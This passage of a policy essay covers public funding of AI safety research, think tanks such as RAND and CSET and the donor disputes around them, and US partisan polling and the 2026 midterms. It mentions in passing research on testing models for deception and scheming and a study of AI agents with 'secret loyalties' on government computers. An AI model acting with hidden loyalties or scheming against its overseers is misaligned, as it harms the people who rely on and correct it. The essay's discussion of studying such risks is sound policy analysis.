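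AISI also relies on companies to give it access to their most advanced models voluntarily. This is a weakness of current policy more than of public funding, because a government, unlike a charity, can pass a law to require access.

The expert panels that award public grants may prefer fashionable proposals to unusual ones, and applicants learn what the panels like. Private grantmakers follow fashions too, and few of them fund this field. Public agencies can back unusual ideas, as ARIA did with its Safeguarded AI programme.

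Bengio accepts that states find it hard to build technical expertise and suggests that regulators rely on private non-profits, which would compete to design better evaluations and safeguards. This would avoid some problems with pay and hiring, but officials would still need enough expertise to judge the evaluations.

### Making companies pay

AI companies create the risk and expect to profit from the technology, so it may seem unfair to ask taxpayers to fund the research. Bengio calls AI risk an economic externality and compares it to the climate damage from fossil fuels. People who would make a factory pay to clean up its waste could reasonably want AI companies to pay for safety research.

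Voluntary contributions from AI developers have been small. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project would cover Anthropic's compute bill for less than two hours. A compulsory levy of 1 percent on Anthropic's compute spending alone would raise about $400 million a year, forty times CAISSI's budget. If every developer had to pay, none could leave the cost to its rivals. Other dangerous industries offer precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates.

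A levy has its own drawbacks. Companies might move some of their computing abroad or charge customers more. A government that relied on the revenue would have a reason to want the industry to grow, and companies might expect a say in how the government spends the money.

Liability, the duty to compensate victims, works best for harms like the Hugging Face attack, where the victim is known and the company responsible can afford to pay. It gives developers a reason to make their own products safer, but not to share what they learn with competitors. It also does little to deter companies from risking a disaster large enough to bankrupt them.

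A levy on companies would change who pays, but the government would still have to decide which research to fund. Someone who wants companies to pay can therefore support a public research programme. The government could also fund the programme from general taxation at first and introduce the levy later.

### Research instead of rules

Some critics think that if AI could kill everyone, governments should stop companies from building it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes this argument and asks why society gives private companies such power. In this view, funding research means accepting that companies will go on building dangerous systems, and it lets politicians appear to act without imposing rules that the companies would resist.

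Britain's record gives this objection some support. AISI is well funded but still depends on companies to grant it access voluntarily. This does not show that Britain would have passed stricter laws without the institute. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Office pays for evaluations so that it can enforce the AI Act.

Rules also depend on research. A law against releasing models with dangerous abilities needs tests that can detect those abilities. A treaty to halt development needs a way to catch violators. Bengio considers this a particular problem for AI because software is easy to modify and hide. One proposal is to design advanced chips so that nobody can secretly use them to train a powerful system. Someone who thinks alignment research is hopeless might still want public money for research of this kind.

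If a halt is meant to be temporary, governments also need a way to decide when to end it, and alignment and evaluation research could help. Supporters of a permanent ban do not need the research for that purpose, but they would still need to verify that everyone was complying.

Research and regulation do compete for politicians' time, and research is much easier to announce. A government that funds an institute and then treats the problem as solved deserves criticism for doing nothing more, not for funding the research.

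### Which objections rule out public funding?

Three of these objections would count against almost any public funding if they were correct: that the risk is negligible, that private funders withdraw a dollar for every public dollar, and that safety research makes the eventual disaster worse. None has strong enough support to justify spending nothing. Even if three quarters of CAISSI's budget displaced private spending of equal value, it would need to reduce the risk by only 12 in 100 million to break even, up from 3 in 100 million.

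The other objections concern how governments raise and spend the money. They are arguments for levies on AI companies, steadier budgets, better pay, legal access to models, and checks that safety research does more than track AI capability. People who want a halt to AI development can ask governments to fund research on how to verify one.

Some of these remedies conflict. To avoid crowding out companies, a government should fund work with no commercial value. But that includes much of alignment theory, which Ren and colleagues think is a poor guide to useful research. Requiring charities to match public grants would bring in more private money but also give the field's few large donors more influence over which projects the government supports.

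## What do think tanks do, and what can only governments do?

Think tanks are research organisations outside government that produce analysis meant to influence policy. They can study existential risk without public money, start quickly and criticise ministers openly. They cannot pass laws, read classified intelligence without permission or force a company to hand over a model.

### The main kinds of institute

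RAND, based in California, is the closest to government. It grew out of a military research project in the 1940s, and federal agencies still pay for much of its work. Its staff write long technical reports, testify to Congress and run a research centre for the Department of Homeland Security.

University centres can draw on their university's professors, students and reputation. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studies AI and other technologies for policymakers in Washington. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, now runs RAND.

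Specialist institutes work almost entirely on AI. Several opened in Washington within a few months in 2023. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) linked most of them to effective altruism. Some pressed for limits on developing advanced models.

General think tanks cover AI alongside subjects such as tax and foreign policy, and many have a political leaning. Brookings, usually placed in the centre or on the centre-left, publishes commentary for a broad audience. The German Marshall Fund works on relations between America and Europe. Its paper *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* advises Europeans to present joint projects with the United States as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children's safety, because "AI safety" has become a contentious phrase in America. On the right, the Heritage Foundation has hosted fellows with technical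 training.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that focuses on technology, began an AI policy programme in April 2023 and renamed it Super Intelligence Policy on 2 November 2026. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond argues that frontier models are already superintelligent by any common-sense definition, because they can work in large teams for weeks and find software flaws that people missed for decades. Nick Bostrom's older, stricter definition requires a system to far exceed people in virtually every domain. Hammond says lawmakers should not treat these systems as an extension of the debate over social media algorithms. The programme's recent work includes a study of how to regulate humanoid robots without accidentally regulating robot vacuum cleaners, and another on the danger that AI agents on government computers have "secret loyalties".

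### Setting a research agenda

Think tanks are good at working out what researchers should study next, because they can consult widely and publish without a minister's approval. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a specialist think tank, published the survey by O'Brien and colleagues in May 2025, about seven months after the team began consulting experts on its design.

The team divided technical research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Most of those invited had written papers the team used as examples of those areas. About one in ten replied, 53 in total. Roughly half of those who described their jobs were academics, and one worked mainly for a government.

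Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements about each area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

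| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
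| Testing for cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

The team chose $10 million because a funder or agency could realistically commit that sum in the near term. Fixing the amount also gave all the respondents the same question, since almost any problem looks tractable with unlimited money. However, the test favours quick, cheap work. Theoretical research came near the bottom, and a theorist could reasonably object that two years is too short. To compensate, the team separately listed the areas that scored much higher on importance than on tractability. The widest gap was for access control (limiting who can reach a model and what they can do with it), which scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability.

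The exact order of the list means little. Only three people rated the tests for weapons-related abilities, and one point less from one of them for importance would have moved that area from second place to fifth. Two of the fifteen areas on the final list scored below the team's own minimum of 4 for tractability. The first statement concerns disasters far smaller than extinction, so the list is a guide to research on severe harm in general.

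O'Brien and colleagues asked Congress and agencies such as the National Science Foundation to fund the most promising areas directly. They wanted larger, longer-term government funding for hard problems such as access control and the security of the AI supply chain. They also suggested offering tax incentives for private research, drawing up an official list of neglected topics, and encouraging companies to let outside researchers test models before release. Spending $10 million on each of the fifteen areas over two years would cost $75 million a year, which is less than AISI's annual budget but more than seven times CAISSI's.

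The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy could only recommend this spending. A government can fund its priorities, as AISI did with its alignment grants, and researchers who ignored a think tank's list of priorities may well apply for a grant.

### Running tests and obtaining secrets

Most think tanks do not test AI models. The non-profits that do, such as METR and Apollo Research, are closer to laboratories. They are well suited to inventing new tests. They are also well suited to investigating accidents, because people may not trust a company or a government to investigate itself. Redwood's chief scientist, for example, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Respondents to the expert survey suggested funding ways to monitor AI agents without direct government control, because such monitoring overlaps with surveillance.

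Governments are better placed to test every leading model routinely. They can pay for the staff and computing power year after year, and they can make access compulsory, though Britain has so far relied on companies' consent. AISI has tested models from many companies over several years, so it can measure trends, which is difficult for a non-profit that a company invites to test one model.

Governments have a much clearer advantage with secret information, such as the details of nuclear weapons. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Intelligence agencies can also learn what foreign laboratories are doing. Some RAND researchers hold security clearances, but the government decides what they may see and publish. But outsiders often have to take conclusions based on secret evidence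 on trust.

### Drafting laws

Think tanks can produce a first draft quickly because they employ specialists with time to think about one subject. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is the best-known example. In a letter to RAND for the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Republican senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. RAND staff were especially involved in the section requiring developers of powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

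But only the president could give those drafts legal force, through an executive order that the next president could revoke. RAND researchers warned of this in April 2024 and advised Congress to consider permanent legislation. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The National Taxpayers Union's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* also argues, from a fiscally conservative position, that federal AI testing will remain vulnerable to changes of leadership until Congress gives it a lasting legal basis and funding.

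Officials are also better suited than think tanks to writing the final text of a law. They know how it will interact with existing law, and voters can hold the politicians they work for responsible for it.

### Training staff

Non-profits have been quicker than governments to find people who understand both AI and policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists and helps them find one- or two-year placements in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Most of its early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of people on loan to government.

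Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. People who apply for such a fellowship probably want that career already, so the programme explains only part of this result.

The government is responsible for keeping these people after their fellowships end, which it can do by offering them permanent posts. A government that doesn't want donors paying its staff could run a similar scheme with public money. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend scholarships and special routes for talented foreigners.

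### Funding others and speaking publicly

Think tanks mostly receive grants, although a few pass money on. For example, RAND used part of a gift from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to start a fund for research on technology and security. Governments can pay for projects too large for any think tank, as AI Forge does with its university teams. Private grantmakers such as BlueDot Impact are better at small, quick awards.

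Think tank staff can speak publicly more easily than civil servants, who have to respect their government's position and sometimes its vocabulary. According to the German Marshall Fund, the US standards agency told partner scientists in March 2025 to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. Think tank staff could keep using the phrase. They can also say that a government's whole approach is wrong, which an official can usually do only after resigning.

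When governments choose to publish, they can still reveal more than think tanks can. No think tank could have written AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, because it relied on years of access to companies' models.

### The dispute over donors

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) reports in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main allies on AI legislation, two of them Republicans, and that each ally had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away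 from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

Horizon placed the fellows. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and another foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna added $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, told the newspaper that fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on policies that mattered to their funder.

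Cruz made a broader accusation in 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in a year, and that Matheny sat on both Horizon's board and the trust that oversees Anthropic. He argued that Biden's order protected established AI companies and threatened free speech. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, so Cruz was wrong to call it the "charitable arm" of the AI companies. But Moskovitz did have a financial interest in Anthropic. He was a major investor in its first funding round, and his stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

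Those details come from the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which also examines CSET. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Matheny then joined the Biden White House and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls.

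By September 2026, Trump officials were attacking the whole effective altruism movement. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes the Pentagon's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", and describes the campaign as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI.

The people and organisations involved deny that donors controlled them:

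- Open Philanthropy said it took no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.
- Horizon says it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows by ideology, and leaves their work to the offices that host them.
- RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, described its role as doing research on important topics and sharing the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND said it had given the White House initial recommendations for some parts of the order.
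- Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

In Buchanan's case, the government also reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, so taxpayers paid for his time at the White House.

These replies are a reasonable answer to the charge that donors gave orders, but a weaker one to the charge that donors chose whom to support. A foundation can change policy without giving instructions by funding people who already share its concerns, because officials then hear from more of them.

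The evidence for this is mixed. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, a goal many effective altruists share. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped. Many people who worry about China's military want the same thing, so Banks might have introduced the bill anyway.

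Donor-funded fellows are only one source of influence. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, and campaign groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). However, a fellow who drafts a senator's questions may have more influence per dollar than a lobbyist who has to wait for a meeting.

### Industry and foreign money

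Anyone who regards Open Philanthropy's money as proof of bias at RAND should be equally suspicious of think tanks that take money from technology companies. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) concludes that existential risk is not urgent, which suits companies that want fewer safety rules. The article discloses that Meta is an unrestricted donor to Brookings, and it ends its discussion of the prospects for general intelligence with the views of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Brookings says that donations did not influence the findings. This may well be true, since many researchers with no link to Meta agreed with LeCun.

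In 2016 reporters obtained thousands of pages of memos and letters between think tanks and corporate donors. An extract on the Election Law Blog says that money often came with assurances to the donors, who included Microsoft. Geier (2016), in *Prestigious Think Tank Says It's Not Pandering to Corporate Donors*, reported that Brookings denied pandering to them.

Governments and defence companies also fund think tanks. The Quincy Institute found that over five years, the top 50 American think tanks received more than $110 million from foreign governments and more than $34.7 million from large defence companies. The German Marshall Fund, which advises Europeans on how to work with Washington, was among the three biggest recipients of foreign government money, with $16.1 million. These totals are minimums, because 18 of the 50 think tanks named no donors.

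Open Philanthropy's role looks unusually large by comparison. Its $97 million for CSET over about three years was nearly as much as all the disclosed foreign government money for 50 think tanks over five years. A centre that gets almost all its income from one foundation has more reason to avoid displeasing it than Brookings has to avoid displeasing Meta, if Meta is one of many Brookings donors. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk of donor influence only if it includes each donor's share of the budget.

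Safety philanthropy and industry money are also becoming harder to separate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next large increase in giving depends on AI companies listing their shares. Think tanks with a right-leaning reputation can still face questions about their donors. Lucas (2026), in *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, criticises a centre-right group, which advises Anthropic on elections, for getting some of its money from the left.

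### Do think tanks change policy?

The best evidence on credibility comes from an experiment by the political scientist Carey Doberstein. He gave Canadian government policy analysts real policy studies and randomly changed the type of organisation named as the author. The text stayed the same, so the label must have caused the differences in credibility he found. Analysts found a report by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, far more credible when they thought an academic had written it. UBC's *Do think tanks matter?* (2016) reports that a university economist's study lost much of its credibility under the name of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank.

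In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein suggests that a think tank report can get plenty of press coverage and still fail to convince sceptical officials. If this is also true of AI, a finding from a university will persuade officials more easily than the same finding from a specialist institute. That strengthens the case for funding university research and gives donors a reason to set up centres inside universities, as Open Philanthropy helped to do with CSET.

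Doberstein studied how civil servants judged written reports, but politicians may prefer a think tank that shares their values. A fellow who talks to a senator every day also does not depend on a label in the same way as a written report does.

In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang analysed citations in documents from congressional committees and 121 American think tanks with a clear ideology. They matched 424,199 references to a database of scientific publications, according to The Journalist's Resource. They found that the use of science in these documents grew about sixfold over 25 years, but that left-leaning think tanks and Democratic-controlled committees cited more of it than right-leaning think tanks and Republican-controlled committees.

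Only 6.7 percent of the nearly 200,000 papers were cited by both sides, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that policy documents citing these shared papers tended to have more influence on other policy work. A think tank may not gain influence just by citing them, since important subjects may attract both parties and more attention anyway. The congressional documents cover every field of science and end in 2021, before ChatGPT.

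Citations can show that someone used a study to support a decision, but not that the study caused it. Claims that RAND influenced Biden's order have the same problem. Cruz observed that the order contained all six policy recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress the month before. RAND may have persuaded the White House, or the official may have recommended things the White House already intended to do. Dated drafts of the order from before and after RAND's advice would help settle which happened.

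## How divided are the parties over AI safety?

American politicians differ sharply by party on how tightly to regulate AI, but their voters differ much less. Someone's view of regulation is a poor guide to their view of existential risk, and you can't tell from either whether they would support public funding for research on that risk.

### Members of Congress

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, published a survey of Congress based on members' public statements and the bills they had proposed. Mathur labelled each member "positive", "critical" or "mixed", usually choosing critical for members who sponsored bills for stronger safeguards and positive for those who wanted deregulation to help AI grow. Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and Mathur changed some labels in response.

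Of the members labeled, nearly 70 percent of Republicans were positive and less than 15 percent critical, while nearly 60 percent of Democrats were critical and less than 15 percent positive. NOTUS puts the number labeled at 256, slightly less than half of Congress, though its party counts (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. Mathur did not find enough material to label the rest, who may be less divided than colleagues who talk about AI often.

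Mathur calls the method "inherently subjective", and the Democratic figure is an example. The first version counted a dozen more Democrats as critical, which would have made the share almost 70 percent, but their press officers objected that "critical" was too simple. Dave Min of California, for example, had warned that AI might cause a revolution if politicians did not prepare for it, but Mathur reclassified him as "mixed" after he sent a milder statement. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member counted as positive. Some Democrats evidently do not want to look hostile to AI, regardless of what they think of the companies.

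The labels are also a poor guide to senators' views on existential risk. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, is an example of a critic because he worried about privacy, and Mike Lee, a Republican, is an example of a supporter because he wanted permits for AI infrastructure to be easier to get. A senator could agree with both of them and have no opinion about extinction. A senator could also want data centres built quickly and models tested by the government for dangerous abilities, which was roughly the position of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

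Congress was less divided in 2024, when the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. The task force produced a 253-page report with more than 80 recommendations. Don Beyer, a Democratic member, told NOTUS that all 24 members had co-sponsored them. The recommendations were not binding, which made agreement easier, but the agreement shows that the subject did not automatically split the parties.

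In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a House Republican proposal to block most state AI laws for ten years. This vote is harder to interpret, because the margin may overstate support for regulation. A day earlier, the proposal had still had a chance. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, announced a compromise with her colleague Ted Cruz and abandoned it in less than 24 hours. Once the proposal was certain to fail, Republicans who liked it had little reason to defend it.

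Some opponents also cared more about states' powers than about AI. When the White House revived the idea that November, Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene objected that states must keep the right to make their own laws "on AI and anything else". Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, described Republicans as openly split over it. The 99 to 1 vote is therefore good evidence that Republicans would not support everything the AI industry demanded, but weak evidence that they wanted strict safety rules.

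Members of both parties still work together on particular bills. The Take It Down Act, which bars publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent, passed the House 409 to 2. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set some national safety rules for AI developers and override some state laws. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* was pessimistic about its chances.

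### Voters

Four polls from 2026 give the clearest comparison of Democratic and Republican voters. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, and Labow (2026) gives the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed registered voters over six days ending on 5 October, and the party figures appear in a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The fourth is a Fox News poll from April.

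| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | 19 | 商傳媒 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| The government should limit data-centre construction | 69% | 43% | 26 | 商傳媒 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% | 68 | *Trump and AI* |

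On the first three questions, most people in both parties gave the same answer. The gap between the parties is smallest on safety and innovation, perhaps because people can choose "safety" in a survey without giving anything up or supporting a particular law. It is much larger when the question mentions Trump, since many people answer such questions based on how they feel about him.

Even so, many Republicans approve of Trump without endorsing his AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI and 42 percent were unsure. A third of Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought his administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

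About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to emphasise economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to emphasise the environment. Politicians who present safety research as a way to keep control of AI can therefore appeal to both parties' voters, but they will probably lose some Republicans if they present it as part of a campaign against data centres.

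Neither party has persuaded the public that it would handle AI better. In the poll reported by Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026), 51 percent of voters chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. An AP-NORC poll let people reject both parties, and 39 percent did, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. Many people who chose a party in the Fox News poll may have had little confidence in it.

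It is unclear whether voters have become more divided over AI in general. In February, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) used Ipsos data to argue that AI had not yet become a partisan issue. In April, 53 percent of Republicans in the Fox News poll had a favourable view of AI, while 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavourable one. But the two polls asked different questions, so comparing them does not show that anyone changed their mind.

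### Views on extinction and research

The best evidence of change comes from polling on human extinction. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives told YouGov that they were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 percent and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The resulting 17-point gap is almost entirely due to liberals becoming more worried. Not all liberals are Democrats and not all conservatives are Republicans, but the groups overlap enough that a similar gap between the parties is likely.

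Other polls find widespread concern about the risk but do not show how it differs by party. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of adults were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. The university surveyed 1,202 people in late September, soon after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of extinction, so the news may have raised the figure. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of early October, 62 percent of voters feared that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

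Support for slowing AI depends on what people think they would give up. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that nearly eight in ten of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to slow or stop development to understand the risks better, yet 69 percent also thought it important to stay ahead of China. An earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, asked 1,277 adults to choose between similar goals. Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) reports that 73 percent said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, and 23 percent said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. A smaller share, 55 percent, said a slowdown would be good, and 13 percent said it would be bad.

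None of these questions is about public spending on safety research. Someone who wants strict regulation might think the companies should pay for the research themselves, and someone who dislikes regulation might prefer research as an alternative. High support for "safety" in a poll is therefore not evidence that voters would accept higher taxes to fund safety research.

Politicians' actions are slightly more informative. The Biden administration set up the Commerce Department's testing centre, and the Trump administration kept it and called for federal research on AI control and interpretability. A congressional committee later voted unanimously for a bill on the centre. Republicans who want less regulation can support such work because it helps the government understand weapons risks and foreign models. But the sums have been small. The centre receives $10 million a year, about three cents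 per American, and neither party has yet had to choose between a large safety research programme and something its voters want more.

### Presidents, senators and activists

President Trump has influenced the Republican position more than anyone else. Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman, told NOTUS that Trump's "hands-off approach" at the start of his second term had set back cooperation in Congress. Vince Fong, a Republican, agreed that the president's leadership was critical but saw it as a reason for confidence. Trump has supported building data centres quickly and opposed a slowdown, mainly because he fears it would give China an advantage.

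Trump's policy has moved towards more oversight, however. In June 2026 he signed an executive order adding some supervision of AI companies. In late September he announced the White House accord with AI companies, and a few days later he formed a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Although the accord left the companies largely to police themselves, these steps make it easier for other Republicans to talk about dangerous AI without seeming to oppose the president.

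In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require companies to submit their most advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. This would create a second public testing body, with much stronger powers than the one at the Commerce Department. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump who remains close to him, has also called for federal action. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes the two men as unlikely allies in a growing backlash against AI.

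Not all of these conservative critics worry about extinction. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Weigel that Trump should listen to religious Americans, workers and people concerned with families and children's safety. Such critics may support controls on chatbots for children without caring about alignment research. Its supporters can count on them for some votes against the AI industry, but not necessarily for a larger research budget.

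On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Democratic congressman Greg Casar proposed the most drastic bill. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the ban would cover existing systems. By then Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

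Most Democrats have more ordinary aims. In a late 2025 article summarised by the Berkman Klein Center, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier described the party as concerned with consumer protection and the concentration of corporate power. They considered these concerns, like Republican doubts about regulation, consistent with each party's past positions on technology. If they are right, the parties disagree about AI regulation mainly because they already disagreed about regulating business. That disagreement need not extend to whether a model could escape human control.

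Presidential hopefuls for 2028 could make the division firmer. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, finds that the front-runners have already taken clearly different positions. In the same series, Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, starts from the need for rules and urges her party to deliver safeguards before 2028. Her Republican counterpart in the series, Nathaniel Moran, also wants safety but starts from competition, arguing that his party can help America win the AI race safely.

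### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

Campaign groups on each side of the AI debate spent money supporting candidates from both parties. The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, and its main rival, Public First, each have one fund for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants one federal law to replace state rules. According to Gage, it received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. Public First says that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the leading companies need binding rules. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm.

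Gage also describes groups she calls "AI populists", which want to make the industry's money a political liability and to make the Democrats the party that opposes it. Together, the safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million on the midterms, while the pro-industry side spent $27.9 million.

Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. Every candidate the populist groups targeted lost. Gage counts this as 11 out of 11, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on two groups' lists, so there were only ten candidates. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats won more than 40 House seats from Republicans, so many would probably have lost anyway. The tenth, the California congressman Jimmy Gomez, is a Democrat, so the national swing cannot explain his defeat.

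Public First's results also followed party lines. The group had tried to build support in both parties, but most of its winning candidates were Democrats. Gage lists four Democrats it supported who won and four Republicans it supported who lost, though one Republican it supported, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, won. The losses leave fewer Republicans in Congress who are indebted to the safety movement for its support, but they do not show that Republican voters rejected AI safety, because other Republicans also did badly.

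Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the overall result. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks it decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters can say this even if the issue only confirmed a choice they had already made, so the poll does not refute Hashim.

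*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so the election was not a vote on extinction either. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A data centre can raise local bills whether or not the models in it are well aligned, so a newly elected critic of AI may have no interest in alignment research.

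Hashim thinks the new Congress will probably pass stronger rules. On the morning after the election, he thought the Democrats might end up with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 in the House. They would then need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most laws require. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, or 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A safety bill with enough votes to pass the Senate would therefore probably still need Trump's approval.

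The Democrats may also disagree among themselves. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to fracture because candidates with very different politics won. Its members now include some who want to halt advanced AI, some who want moderate rules and some who mainly want cheaper electricity. Casar's bill already differs more from Trahan's than Trahan does from her Republican co-sponsor.

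### Is the division peculiar to the United States?

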